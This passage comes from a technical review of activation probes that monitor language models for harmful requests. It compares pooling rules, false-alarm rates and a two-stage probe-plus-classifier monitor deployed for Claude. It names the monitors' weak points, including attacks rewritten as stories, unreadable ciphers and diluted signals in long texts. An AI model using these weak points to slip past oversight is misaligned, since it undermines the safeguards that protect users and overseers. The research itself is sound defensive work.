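A rule that never dilutes a dangerous passage never dilutes a mistake either. Suppose a probe wrongly gives a harmless token a score above the threshold once in 10,000 tokens, and that these errors are independent. With the maximum as the pooling rule, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless text is then:

100 tokens: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

10,000 tokens: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

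To keep the false-alarm rate at 1 percent for texts of 10,000 tokens, the probe could wrongly flag only about one token per million. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a context and one misleading sentence may produce several high scores. False alarms therefore still increase with text length, but more slowly than this calculation implies.

The MultiMax probe shows this increase. Kramár and colleagues designed it for long inputs by replacing the weighted average in an attention probe with a maximum:

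score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Here yₜ is the hidden state at position t after a small neural network has transformed it, and vₕ is a learned vector for head h. Each head selects its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results, so the evidence can come from several places in the prompt. The version in the table missed almost no long attacks. But a version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1 percent of short ones.

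Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum removes many of these errors. In the worked example, a stray +6 among tokens that score −1 gives a window average of −0.3, while a dangerous passage longer than the window keeps its full score. Kramár and colleagues chose this kind of probe for their further experiments, with 10-token windows and attention weights inside each window. On long prompts, it performed nearly as well as the attention probe trained on such prompts, without the extra training, which cost 22 times as much. It did less well on disguised attacks, missing 42 percent of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

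### Risky words in harmless conversations

Biologists and chemists use many of the same words as someone who wants to build a weapon. Probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens often raise false alarms on these words, even after training on many harmless technical texts, according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026). An attention-weighted probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) made a similar mistake. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency".

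He and colleagues average the scores in every window of 16 tokens and then average the eight highest windows:

score = (z̄₍₁₎ + … + z̄₍₈₎) / 8

Here z̄₍₁₎ is the highest window average, z̄₍₂₎ the second highest, and so on. During training they also add a penalty when the scores of the suspicious windows in a harmless conversation vary widely, to discourage isolated peaks. They don't apply it to harmful conversations because the evidence may lie in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

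The rule mainly requires the evidence to span more than a word or phrase. He and colleagues describe it as requiring evidence from several regions, but the windows can overlap, and a single passage of 23 tokens can fill all eight.

The results are in log-space AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent and gives low rates more weight. Random guessing scores about 2 percent. On requests about chemical weapons in Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier method using 16-token windows scored 78.9 percent. Averaging the eight highest windows raised this to 81.0, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7. Repeated training runs varied by more than 2 points, so the gain from the penalty in this model could be due to chance, although both changes also helped in Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

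The new probe still performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Risky words appear throughout these conversations, so a discussion among experts can produce the same steady signal as a harmful plan.

### When averaging works

McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the Gemini ranking. They wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, where the text suggests that significant harm could result, such as a user asking a chatbot for medical advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples of roughly 20 to 200 words each. The six test sets came from other sources and contained no text longer than 4,000 tokens.

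Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best and performed similarly, and the best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. Last-token probes consistently performed poorly. Taking the maximum or the maximum of rolling means also worked less well than the top three methods, but nearly matched them on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test cases.

The mean and the softmax rule may have given similar results because McKenzie and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 5. At that temperature, a token that scores +6 gets only about four times the weight of one that scores −1, so if their probe's scores were about this size, the softmax rule was close to a plain average.

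McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token, so a pooling rule that concentrates on a few tokens loses context. They base this on visualizations of the probe's scores and did not test it, for example by shortening the texts or diluting them with harmless material. In one of their handwritten tests, however, a request for help with harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

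He and colleagues tested most of these rules on both kinds of text. Their conversations about chemical and biological weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, and the high-stakes texts, from McKenzie and colleagues, averaged about 300. The table gives log-space AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven chemical test sets and six high-stakes ones.

| Pooling rule | Chemical weapons | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|
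| Mean | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Softmax | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Attention | 75.1% | 69.7% |
| Attention within rolling windows, then maximum | 70.1% | 62.8% |
| 16-token windows with softmax-weighted training | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| Eight highest windows, with penalty | 81.7% | 66.5% |

On the high-stakes texts, the mean does slightly better than the rule that works best for chemical weapons, but on the longer texts it is 26 points behind. Length could explain this, but the topics also differ, and He and colleagues read a different kind of internal vector in each case (MLP outputs for chemistry and attention outputs for the high-stakes texts). The choice of vector also affects scores. On chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs scored 7 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream, depending on the model.

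The ranking also depends on the harmless examples. In Gemma 2, the mean probe was better than the eight-window rule at distinguishing attempts to get help with biological weapons from ordinary chats. But when the harmless conversations were also about biology, the mean probe scored 26 percent and the eight-window rule scored 74 percent. A likely reason is that the mean captures a conversation's general topic, which is enough only when the harmless texts are about something else.

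The effect of prompt length on averaging is well established, since Kramár and colleagues tested the same probes on short and long prompts and the results match the arithmetic of averaging. It is much less certain that some concepts occupy more tokens than others. Differences in the best pooling rule suggest that they do, but none of these studies counted the tokens that carry each concept's signal and tested whether that count predicts the best rule.

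### Averages and single tokens in reasoning traces

Early results on reasoning traces seemed to clearly favor max pooling. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the prompt and the trace whether a model's final answer would be harmful. In the first version, from May 2026, they reported that mean and last-token pooling were close to chance, while max pooling reached an AUROC of up to 95 percent. They suggested that the signal appears at only a few tokens in a long trace, so averaging hides it.

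A later revision, which covers seven models instead of four, reverses the result for the mean. Across all models and kinds of training data, Chrabąszcz and colleagues now report an average AUROC of 92.5 percent for the maximum, 91.3 for the mean and 72.0 for the last token. The maximum did better than the mean in 18 of 28 comparisons, and the last token did worse than both in all 28. If averaging works this well, signs of harmfulness probably occur at many tokens in the trace, contrary to the original explanation.

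Their maximum also differs from the one in the table of rules. A small network transforms the hidden state at each token. The probe then takes the highest value of each coordinate across tokens and classifies the resulting vector. These values can come from different tokens, so the vector may not match the transformed state at any single position. A high score therefore doesn't show that one token contained the whole signal.

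The last token's weakness seems to come partly from the data used to train the probes. When the probes were trained on the models' own traces, the last token averaged 85.5 percent across the seven models, against 95.4 for the mean and 96.0 for the maximum. When they were trained on existing responses inside a fixed question template, the last token fell to 53.3 percent, while the mean and the maximum fell only to 84.4 and 87.8. The final token of a question template plays a different role from the final token of a reasoning trace, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other. Pooling over many tokens reduces the effect of this mismatch.

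The last-token probe's estimate is also unstable within a trace, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who read it one token later could reach a different decision about the same trace.

On other tasks, a single token can be the better choice. EleutherAI, a research organization, compared pooling rules in two small Gemma models on many classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. The mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets, and the last token beat the mean on the other. EleutherAI also tested an attention probe that can learn to prefer early or late positions:

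aₜ ∝ exp(q · hₜ + p t)

If the learned number p is 0, position has no effect. If p is 5, each token gets about 148 times the weight of the one before it, apart from the effect of q, so the probe is nearly a last-token probe. A negative p gives more weight to earlier tokens. This probe beat the mean on most datasets when it had eight heads, each with its own q and p, but results were mixed with one head.

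An operator can also make a single token more informative, as with the inserted assistant headers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information and applied a probe to the last token of that question. This probe performed about as well as the EMA probe but takes more compute, because the model has to process the question.

### Probes on live traffic

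A monitor that averages its scores over a complete conversation cannot raise an alarm until the model finishes its answer. An exponential moving average (EMA) can be computed during the answer because it needs only the current score and the previous average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Claude that uses an EMA.

The difficulty lies in the training labels, which cover whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to nerve gas. An ordinary training objective would push the probe's estimate for the shared paragraph toward 50 percent, because one copy has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the scores over the last 16 tokens and then weight the training error at each position:

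z̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

loss = Σ wₜ · errorₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

With the temperature τ set to 1, positions with low scores have almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening paragraph a low score in both conversations. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a high weight and adds a lot to the loss, which suits a system where one alarm can stop an answer. Removing either the window or the weighting made the probe worse at detecting recorded jailbreaks, and removing both made it worst. At inference, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token window because it needs less storage.

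The probe is the first of two stages. It scores every conversation using hidden states from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier that the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The classifier therefore reviewed about 110 conversations for each one the system would have refused.

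The system used about one fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that reads every conversation. In roughly 1,700 hours of testing, hired attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. None found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are for the two stages together, so they don't show how well the pooled probe would resist attacks on its own.

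Kramár and colleagues do not say which pooling rule the deployed Gemini probes use, but their experiments also support using two stages. A probe that sent only uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues detected 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language-model classifier. False alarms do much less harm if a second classifier checks them, so an operator can lower the probe's threshold and accept many more of them. The second classifier cannot correct the probe's misses, however, because it receives only the conversations the probe flags. Pooling that dilutes the signal from a short passage is therefore especially harmful in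 the first stage.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that a small amount of suitable data can help as much as a better rule. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of text the monitor would read raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94.

### Where a signal is readable and where it acts

If taking the maximum score over tokens works better than taking the mean, the probe can detect the concept most clearly at a few tokens, but this does not show that the model uses the hidden states at those tokens. An attention probe computes both a score and a weight for each token. For a text about a signal jammer, the attention probe from McKenzie and colleagues gave its highest score to "jammer" but its highest weights to "research" and "purposes", and classified the text as low-stakes. The scores and the weights would therefore place the concept at different words, and neither comes from the model's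 own computation.

A probe may perform poorly at the last token because it reads too early a layer, even if the model uses that position. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer, at 39 percent of the model's depth, using an early probe design. In the models Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied, safety verdicts reached the final input token only in the second half of the network. Comparing the pooling rules, each at its own best layer, could test this explanation.

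The ranking also depends on how easily each pooling rule can be learned. EleutherAI's attention probe can match a last-token probe by learning a large p, so in principle it can do at least as well. But on the datasets where the last token beat the mean, the attention probe was not clearly better, and the results were noisy. A pooling rule may perform poorly because the probe had too little training data to find a signal that is there.

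Like SALO, a pooled probe cannot detect a request that the model fails to decode. He and colleagues tested this with simple ciphers. Their probes had an AUROC of about 60 percent when the model could not read the cipher. After fine-tuning taught the model to decode it, the same probes reached up to 98.85 percent without being retrained. The positions and the pooling rule were unchanged, so the improvement came from changes in the model's hidden states.

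An experimenter could test whether the readable tokens also affect the output by replacing the hidden states at the 20 highest-scoring positions with states from a matched harmless text, then comparing the effect with that of replacing 20 random positions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment, which steers a model with the weight vector of an attention probe to test whether the direction the probe reads can change behaviour. The steering vector does not include the probe's query vector, which determines how much each position counts, so the experiment does not test whether the model uses the positions that the probe weights most heavily.
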